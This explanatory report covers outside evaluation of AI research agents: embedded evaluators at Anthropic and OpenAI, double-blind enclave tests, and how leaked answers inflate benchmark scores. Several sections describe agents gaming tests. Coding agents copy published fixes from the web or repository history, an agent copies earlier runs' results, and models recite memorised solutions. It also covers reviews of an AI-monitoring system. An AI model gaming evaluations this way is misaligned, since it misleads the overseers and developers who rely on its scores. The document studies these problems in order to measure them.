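A laboratory that shared its training pipeline would take a bigger risk than these donors did. Changing the names of products and people made PharmaCo safe to use, and an agent can work without the real names. The valuable secrets in a training pipeline are its methods, and an evaluator couldn't disguise those without hiding what the agent has to improve.

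An old snapshot would be easier for a laboratory to share, such as a pipeline it retired two years ago, when much of the content had become common knowledge. But a recent model may have learned that knowledge from papers, so it could solve the old problems from memory even though the files were never public. An abandoned project might be a better choice, since nobody has published its results and the laboratory has less reason to guard them. A laboratory that had failed commercially would have even less to protect, although its creditors might want to sell the records.

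### What the model's provider receives

As in a shadow evaluation, the company that runs the model receives whatever the agent reads. In PharmaCo, agents with access to everything read nearly 29 files and records per run. That is a small fraction of the total, but agents look for the files that matter to the task, so over repeated runs the company may receive most of what the task depends on.

A grader model receives even more sensitive material. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three agents in PharmaCo and also graded most of the criteria, using reference notes. OpenAI's servers therefore handled the tasks, much of the evidence and a description of what a good answer contains. If OpenAI trained a later model on those records, that model could have an advantage on PharmaCo that a web search would not reveal.

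To avoid leaking the commercial tasks, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 analyse agents' failures on public tasks only. But all six sets of commercial scores in their paper come from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those runs had probably already sent some of the startups' code to the providers. Kio's method has the same gap if a submitted agent calls an outside model, because the model's provider sees the tasks even though the agent's developers don't.

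The harm depends on how long the provider stores the text, who can read it and whether the provider may train on it. An evaluator can negotiate all three terms but will find it hard to check compliance. An evaluator who hosts an open model, as Deng and colleagues did in their public tests, avoids the problem. Closed models would need protected hardware to run beside the copy.

When an AI laboratory supplies the environment, the company running the tested model may be a competitor. If Anthropic donated its pipeline and an evaluator tested a GPT model on it, the agent would send OpenAI each file of Anthropic's code that it read. Anthropic would probably allow only its own models to use the copy. This would keep its secrets inside the company, but the evaluator could no longer compare different developers' models, and Claude might already have trained on the code.

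Evaluators can at least look for signs of a leak by holding some tasks in reserve. They can use half the tasks for routine testing, withhold the other half from every provider until a new model comes out, and then run that model on both halves. If its gain over older models is much larger on the routine half than on the reserve, the routine tasks have probably leaked. But each check exposes some of the reserve, so the evaluator needs a steady supply of new tasks. PharmaCo has only eight tasks, so a reserve of four would be too small to distinguish a leak from luck.

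## Giving outside evaluators access without releasing the environment

A company that can't release its research environment can let an outside evaluator work inside it. The company gives the evaluator a desk, a laptop and roughly an employee's permissions, and the evaluator tests agents on the systems that researchers use every day. Nobody has to disguise employees' messages, build a stand-in for the cluster or worry about what a copy leaves out. The evaluator, who doesn't work for the company, also chooses the tasks and reads the results. That independence is the main thing missing from companies' own measurements.

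An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. In the pipeline example, she could choose the March slowdown as a task from the team's records instead of accepting one the company had chosen. She could also check whether the model had been trained on the repository that contains the fix. At Anthropic, she could have people rate a sample of the work that Claude supposedly led.

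Outside evaluators can also submit a test without getting direct access themselves. Google DeepMind and several partners tried this in August 2026 by running secret prompts on a closed model inside protected hardware, so that neither side saw what the other had supplied. If the method worked for research tasks, an evaluator could test a GPT model in Anthropic's pipeline without showing OpenAI the pipeline's code.

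### From a pledge to a contract

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access.

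Two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

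A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access and says METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Bottom-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the bottom tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

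OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

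On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below come from the Reuters reports and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
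| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
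| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are brief pilots, give no access to Slack, and limit whom the evaluators can talk to.

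### Access used for something else

These arrangements examine whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. They aren't designed to measure how well agents do research, but they involve much of the same access that a research test needs. The resources OpenAI says it may provide include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, technical documentation and conversations with the responsible engineers. To test research ability, an evaluator would also need computing time, a log of past jobs to draw tasks from, and permission to let an agent attempt those tasks.

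An outside evaluator would probably also want a frozen copy of the environment, but the company could build it on its own machines, where its data and access rules already apply. Nobody would need to disguise the methods in the code.

The closest work so far is METR's review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how its staff use its models. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before full automation.

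METR's review is good evidence that an evaluator with special access can still disagree with its host in public. It is weaker evidence about what the agents can do, because METR assessed Anthropic's argument and did not give the agents tasks. If an embedded evaluator also ran the tasks, readers would have independent results to compare with the company's figures.

METR has also shown that several companies will accept the same process. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies. A similar exercise for research ability could use one definition of success and one rule for unclear cases at all four companies, which would make the results much easier to compare than OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's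 26%.

### What the host still controls

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also be hacked. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, according to METR's list of updates. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. If evaluators use only company devices on company premises, as they did in OpenAI's summer pilot, a break-in at their own office would expose much less.

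Some precautions make the evaluation worse. If a manager is listening, an engineer may be reluctant to tell an evaluator that a result is misleading, and METR has asked for private interviews with staff. The ban on working at two laboratories also makes it harder for an evaluator to notice that Anthropic and OpenAI use the same word for different levels of supervision. An evaluation organization could partly compensate by giving its separate teams a shared rating guide.

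OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, remaining staff may be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

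Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, but readers won't know what it was. If an engineer mentioned that the team had calculated a success rate after dropping the jobs on which agents did worst, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need to find the original list of jobs. It might not have access to the system that holds the list.

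A company can also influence the result by deciding what evaluators see. It might offer a tidy repository that its agents know well, or a team whose work is easy to check. Evaluators can guard against this by drawing tasks at random from a complete log of jobs, including those people abandoned. Someone outside the team that produces the log should check it for gaps.

Random selection also helps with the shortage of evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and something would go unreviewed. He is probably right about a search for hidden dangers, because one missed incident can matter more than everything the team read. Measuring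 a success rate is easier, because a random sample of 100 jobs would usually give a figure within about ten percentage points of the true one, even if the company ran many thousands of jobs.

### Who pays and who publishes

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations of AI companies, although Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access and tokens (the units companies use to measure use of their models). It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from laboratories, but it still needs their permission. An evaluator that loses access can't do this work, and the company may then give access to another evaluator that has caused less trouble.

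Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture could still do careful work, but outsiders would find it hard to trust a favourable result.

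A fund that several companies pay into and none of them controls would weaken the link between evaluators' fees and their findings. But Anthropic and OpenAI would still pick the evaluators, as they do now.

Publication is the hardest term to settle because the evidence for a finding is often a company secret. If an agent cut the cost of training by a tenth, the most convincing proof would be the change it made, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have good reason to redact that. The evaluator could still publish its grading method, the number of jobs the agent attempted and the agent's success rate, none of which would help a rival much.

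Readers also need to know whether a redaction matters. METR states in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers who trust METR can treat the remaining gaps as minor. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expect more openness in future.

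Chan and colleagues suggest sharing commercially sensitive or personal measurements only with auditors or key government officials. Governments could collect figures such as the share of computing power that goes to each use, then publish totals for the whole industry. Officials would learn how fast research was being automated, and no company would have to reveal its position to rivals. But people who hadn't seen each company's figures couldn't check the totals, so this works better for setting policy than for settling arguments about a particular model.

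### Rights that don't depend on an invitation

The pledges of September 2026 are voluntary, and so is the White House accord in which six technology companies agreed to outside auditors. A company could end its arrangement at any time.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies or when the model may pose systemic risks. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This power covers the model, but it is less clear that it extends to the experiment logs, chat and computing cluster that an agent would need for a realistic research task.

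In Illinois, SB 315 is due to require audits from 2028. An audit would cover the research environment only if the auditor had to verify claims about what happens there, such as how much work agents do without supervision. Amodei has asked for more. In June he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including automated AI research, The Decoder reports. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. Such a law would give evaluators a stronger claim to access a company's research environment than any agreement so far.

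### Putting two secrets in one machine

A company has to trust an embedded evaluator with its secrets, and it usually learns the evaluator's test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods did especially little to protect the evaluator's privacy.

Google's August pilot, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced, protected both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights are secret. There were two sets of prompts:

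- MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied prompts from the reserve of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, ran this test and judged the answers.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

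The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. The test ran in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing area whose contents its operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so a technician who read the memory directly would get only scrambled data.

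Remote attestation lets people outside the enclave check which software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs these hashes and sends them to the people checking. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and compare its hash with the signed one.

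The full procedure has six steps:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides request the signed fingerprints and check that they match the software they expect.
3. The company uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the answers. All of this travels over encrypted connections.
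4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts may call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts.
6. The enclave releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and then shuts down.

In the pilot, AVERI's staff received the model's encrypted answers and evaluated them. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

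### How much the pilot relied on Google

An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire against them. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider has an interest in the test. Here, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so Google operated the machine that held the prompts it wasn't supposed to see.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to trust Google in two other ways. First, Gemini's software included proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or restrict it to the agreed list. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint because each build requires private signing keys.

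None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The security company NCC Group (2025) had assessed this enclave service for Google and found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation. The version it assessed used Intel's attestation service, so a future test could avoid relying on Google for at least attestation. Evaluators could also rent the enclave from a cloud company whose models aren't being tested.

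Small mistakes in attestation can undo the protection. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits of a similar service that Meta had built for WhatsApp. The company found that an attestation report wasn't tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who obtained one could have presented it indefinitely from a fake server. Meta fixed this by adding a fresh random number to every report, and the method Trask and colleagues describe includes the same safeguard. An evaluator therefore needs someone who can audit the particular setup, because a general assurance that it uses an enclave isn't enough.

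The technology has advanced quickly. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tested an earlier version with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Two years later, both the model and the prompts were secret. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

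### From prompts to a week of research

The pilot's model answered prompts on a single H100, an Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A research agent may work for days and train other models, and all of this work would have to happen inside the protected area.

Size is the easiest obstacle to estimate. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s just to hold it in memory. The experiments in RE-Bench would take another 640 gigabytes, or eight more H100s. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next milestone. They put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, so the main difficulty is linking many protected machines securely. A few processors would be enough for tasks as small as ResearchGym's if the model were also small.

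The approval step would also have to change. In the pilot, both sides could review code before it ran, but a research agent writes its code as it works, so nobody could approve it all in advance. Limiting the agent to a short list of harmless functions would prevent most useful experiments. The designers would instead have to let it run any code and block every route out of the enclave. That would cut the agent off from the web, which human researchers use constantly. The designers could load a saved collection of papers and documentation, but choosing it would bring back the problem of experts selecting the files.

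Testing a GPT model in Anthropic's pipeline would involve three sets of secrets: OpenAI's weights, Anthropic's code and the evaluator's tasks. Trask and colleagues found that even with only two parties, the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing costs. A third party would add more of both, and OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors. It might be easier to start by testing one company's model in its own environment, with only the evaluator's tasks kept secret.

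Finally, someone has to decide which results may leave the enclave. Releasing only a score would reveal almost nothing about the pipeline, but outsiders couldn't see how the agent earned it. The ResearchGym team found that an agent had copied results from earlier runs, but only because they could read its records. An agent's records from an enclave would contain Anthropic's code and perhaps its unpublished methods, so Anthropic wouldn't want to release them. Attestation wouldn't help, because it proves which software ran, not whether the agent solved the task honestly or whether Anthropic had loaded a complete environment. An embedded evaluator could check both on Anthropic's premises and publish the score with her opinion of it. OpenAI would first have to agree to let her read its model's records there.

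## How much leaked answers raise scores

Keeping an environment secret costs money and makes results harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy is easier to justify if leaks badly distort scores on public tests. If leaks add only a point or two, evaluators may do better with a public test that anyone can rerun.

### What the size of the effect depends on

Let *c* be the share of tasks whose answers have leaked to the agent, *p* the agent's success rate on clean tasks and *q* its success rate on leaked ones. Then

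observed score = (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*.

Suppose 30% of the tasks have leaked, and the agent solves 40% of the clean tasks and 90% of the leaked ones. Its observed score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, or 55%. If it would also have solved 40% of the leaked tasks without the leaks, then the leaks raised its score by 15 percentage points.

Leaks add *c* × (*q* − *p*) to the score, so they matter little if they are rare or if the agent would have solved the tasks anyway. An agent that solves 85% of clean tasks gains only 1.5 points from the same leaks.

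This calculation assumes that the leaked tasks are as hard as the clean ones, which they may not be. A bug may have leaked because many people wrote about it, and it may also be easier to fix because the surrounding code is well documented. If the agent would have solved 60% of the leaked tasks without seeing the answers, the leaks added 9 points rather than 15.

The best way to measure how much a leak raises scores is to run the same agent on the same tasks with the leak closed. Evaluators can block a web page, but they can't remove something a model learned in training, short of training another model without it. As a result, studies of run-time leaks often measure a change in scores, while studies of training leaks mostly show that a model has seen the material.

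### What models remember from training

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and used it to track progress for its safety framework. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An early sign of trouble was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

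OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could use 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out what the other model had memorized. A judge model looked for details that GPT-5 hadn't supplied, and a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints that had given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the task's description and fix, including line numbers.

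This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many tasks had leaked or how much the leaks had raised scores. A model may solve a task without relying on a fix it can recite under questioning, and it may also benefit from material it can't recite.

The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a leak of that size could be mistaken for half a year of progress. This estimate is rough because some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped on tasks that nobody found suspicious.

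Leaked answers help more when tasks are faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, like those in SWE-rebench V2, required a function name that was not in the task description, and an agent that remembers the name can pass them. On these tasks *p* is close to zero, so a leak can take an agent from almost certain failure to passing.

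Evidence about research tasks is older and less direct. In 2024, MLE-bench found no correlation between a model's familiarity with a Kaggle competition's web pages and its score. Rewording the competition descriptions to hide their origin also left the agent's scores about the same. These results are reassuring about 2024 models, but they are weak evidence about stronger agents, because a weak agent may recognize a competition and still be unable to build a winning entry.

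By March 2026, agents were doing much better on these competitions. Meta's AIRA2 develops many candidate programs at once, keeps the best and combines them. In 24 hours, it ranked ahead of about 81.5% of human entries on average across 30 competitions. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AIRA2* that it is hard to tell how much of the improvement from extra computing comes from reasoning rather than recall. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so the underlying model may have trained on them.

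They also point out that a longer search could simply give the model more chances to recall a solution. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of recalling the winning method on each attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that it recalls the method at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Because the agent gets a score for every attempt, it can tell which idea works best, so a method it rarely recalls could still determine the result of a three-day run.

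### What agents look up during the test

An agent with a browser can look up a leaked answer instead of remembering it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on question sets that included Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions. They logged the pages that the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets.

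This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The agent sometimes worked out its own answer, compared it with the published one and switched to the published one.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 0.15). That could reorder two closely matched models, but it wouldn't give a poor agent a good score.

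In the rerun, with the site blocked, the agent Sonar Deep Research did worse on the contaminated questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A simpler comparison had missed this effect, since the agents had done no better on the contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions were probably harder for Sonar Deep Research than the others, so the extra difficulty had cancelled out the help from the leaked answers.

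Han and colleagues looked for copies on only one website, so 3% is probably an underestimate. When they limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages on other websites also contained answers, although some of the excluded pages may have been legitimately useful.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers on any site. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose search records are open, on six sets of medical questions. A language model judged whether the pages the agent read contained the answer. Measured against human labels on one set, its judgments caught 83% of the leaks with no false positives.

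The table below applies the formula to their published counts. Its last column is *c* × (*q* − *p*), which assumes that leaked and clean questions were equally hard.

| Question set | Leaked share (*c*) | Score on the rest (*p*) | Score on leaked questions (*q*) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 2.0% | 23.3% | 100% | 1.5 |
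| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 40.3% | 73.9% | 0.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 7.7% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 0.2 |

The agent found answers to almost a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, but gained only about 2.4 points because it already did well on those questions. On the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, three leaked questions out of 149 added 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches found no benchmark-related page, a gap that matches the reported figure. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than leaks.

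Leaked answers can have little effect on a score even when an agent finds them often. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

Anthropic slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, in March 2026 after finding some unintended solutions, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

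### When coding agents find the published fix

Bug-fixing agents can gain much more from the web, because the complete fix is often there. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports a review of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. An auditing model read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It found that in 57% of the runs, the agent had looked up the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, the agent had searched the repository's own history for the fix.

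Cursor then removed the history and blocked all websites except those needed to install software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Between 57% and 66% of the runs used a leaked fix, depending on how much the two patterns overlap. If leaks account for the whole 14.1-point drop, the formula implies that they raised the success rate on the affected tasks by about 21 to 25 points. Opus 4.8 could therefore have fixed most of these bugs without looking up the answer, so counting lookups would greatly exaggerate how much of its score depended on them.

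The effect on comparisons between models is more worrying. Cursor repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. The table shows results for each model at its highest listed effort setting. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

| Model | Usual setup | History and web closed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
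| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the usual setup but by 6.0 with the leaks closed, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappears. A forecaster who used the usual scores would largely be measuring how much better the newer model had become at finding published fixes. The GPT models that Cursor tested generally had smaller gaps between the two setups, so the problem doesn't simply grow with ability.

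Cursor has a commercial interest in this result. It competes with other developers' models and says it prefers evaluations built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, which looks better if public benchmarks are unreliable. But the result also makes Cursor look bad, because its model Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, where its score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 14-point gap is also uncertain for technical reasons. Blocking web access removes documentation as well as published fixes, so some of the lost points may have come from legitimate help. Cursor used test environments from before the maintainers removed the later history, so newer ones should be less exposed. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that lookups became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Another team could easily measure a gap of 8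 or 18 points.

### Detecting leaks, and what each test misses

Some benchmark designers put a canary string, a long random sequence that shouldn't occur anywhere else, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the string, and if it succeeds, it has almost certainly trained on a marked file. But the string doesn't help when someone copies a question into a forum post without it, or when a test is based on a bug fix that had already been on GitHub for years. Removing marked files also depends on the developer, as OpenAI acknowledges when it calls for strict adherence to canary strings.

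Evaluators can search the web and public code collections for copies of the answers instead. *AgentSeal*, a tool for this purpose, found the fixes for 234 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in repositories other than the original ones. It is not known when those copies appeared, and some may come from projects that copied the benchmark. In an index of the kind of code used to train models, AgentSeal found a direct match for only 12 tasks. Such searches show where a model could have seen an answer, but they can't confirm that it did.

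Membership inference tries to answer that question from the model's own probabilities. Models usually find text from their training data more predictable than similar text they haven't seen. For a text made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (the words or parts of words that a model processes), an evaluator can calculate the average

(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. An unusually high average suggests that the model has seen the text.

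The method often fails because the evaluator doesn't know what counts as unusual. Routine code is predictable whether or not the model has trained on it, so the comparison text must be equally routine and certain to be new. Many companies also don't release the probabilities. Questioning the model, as OpenAI did, avoids both problems, but it misses models that have learned from a text they can't recite.

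MLE-bench reworded its tasks to test whether models relied on the original wording. If a model's score falls after rewording, it may have been recognizing the text, although the new version could also be less clear. If the score stays the same, the model may still recognize the problem itself. For example, an agent that remembered a published speed-up for a training pipeline could still apply it after an evaluator renamed everything in the pipeline and rewrote the request.

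Another approach is to compare scores on tasks from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, much as the SWE-rebench team compared older and newer bug fixes. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) does this with facts that change over time. It groups questions about facts from before the cutoff and about later updates into short time intervals to show when scores fall.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) found that whether scores fall after a model's training cutoff depends heavily on how people write the questions. Fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from a text produced very different patterns from questions that a language model wrote from the same text. The team also had a language model transform the questions in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which earlier researchers had reported a clear fall after the cutoff. The fall disappeared, though the models tested were the same.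 Scores that stay level across the cutoff are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

Scores can also fall for reasons other than leaks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 search questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. On the older BrowseComp questions, one model answered 44.5% without tools when given four attempts. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, although people needed about the same effort for both.

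Some of that gap may come from leaked questions, but a model can also answer an old question from general knowledge without having seen it. Attributing the whole gap to contamination could therefore overstate how much leaks raise scores.

A fifth test gives a model two matched sets of tasks, one public and one private. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems written to resemble a public set called GSM8K, as evidence that many families of models had trained on the public problems. Matched sets work well for school mathematics because people can write many similar problems at the same level. Research tasks are much harder to match, and small sets also differ by chance. For example, nobody knows how much of the gap in scores between SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial sets comes from harder code.

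Evaluators can look for run-time leaks in the agent's logs. Searching the logs for the web addresses of benchmark-related sites is quick but unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent's search results included such a site, the agent did better on four question sets and worse on two. Many of those pages didn't contain the answer. Evaluators therefore have to check what the agent read and whether it used that material, but commercial research agents often don't show their full search records.

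Blocking the leak and rerunning the test is more convincing, but it can remove useful help or leave the agent with misleading search results. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a searchable library after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. Fruitless searching had led them away from answers they could have given from memory. An evaluator who blocks some pages and sees scores fall sharply therefore can't assume that the blocked answers account for the whole drop.

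None of these methods detects the effect of practising on similar tasks.

### Whether research gains less from a leak

Leaked bug fixes are unusually easy to use. The fix is often a few lines of code that an agent can copy in seconds, and the tests were written to accept it. A research result usually takes more work to reproduce. For example, GPT-5 didn't beat any ResearchGym baseline even after the researchers told it the core ideas. Such hints would probably be more help to the agents in the 2026 shadow evaluation, which did most of their engineering unaided.

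Research tasks can also leak their answer keys, which can let an agent score well however hard the research is. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the agent AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks drawn from recent research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of them. The team then read all the code the agent had written and found possible problems in five of the 11.

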